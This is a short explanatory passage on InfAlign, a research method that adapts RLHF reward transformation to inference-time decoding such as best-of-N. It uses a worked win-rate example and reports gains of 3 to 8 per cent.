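InfAlign keeps the decoding method and trains the model to suit it. Suppose one model always writes replies that beat 70 per cent of the base model's, while another writes replies that beat 90 per cent half the time and 40 per cent the other half. The first is better for a single reply, because the second averages only 65 per cent. But with best-of-4, which generates four replies and keeps the best, the second averages 87 per cent. Balashankar and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF can find the best model for a given decoding method if developers transform the reward to suit that method. They first convert each reward into the share of base-model replies it beats, then reshape that number for the decoding method. In their tests,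 this raised win rates by 3 to 8 per cent over other training methods when the trained model and the base model used the same decoding method. Users still have to wait for best-of-N to finish, but they get a better reply from the same number of candidates.
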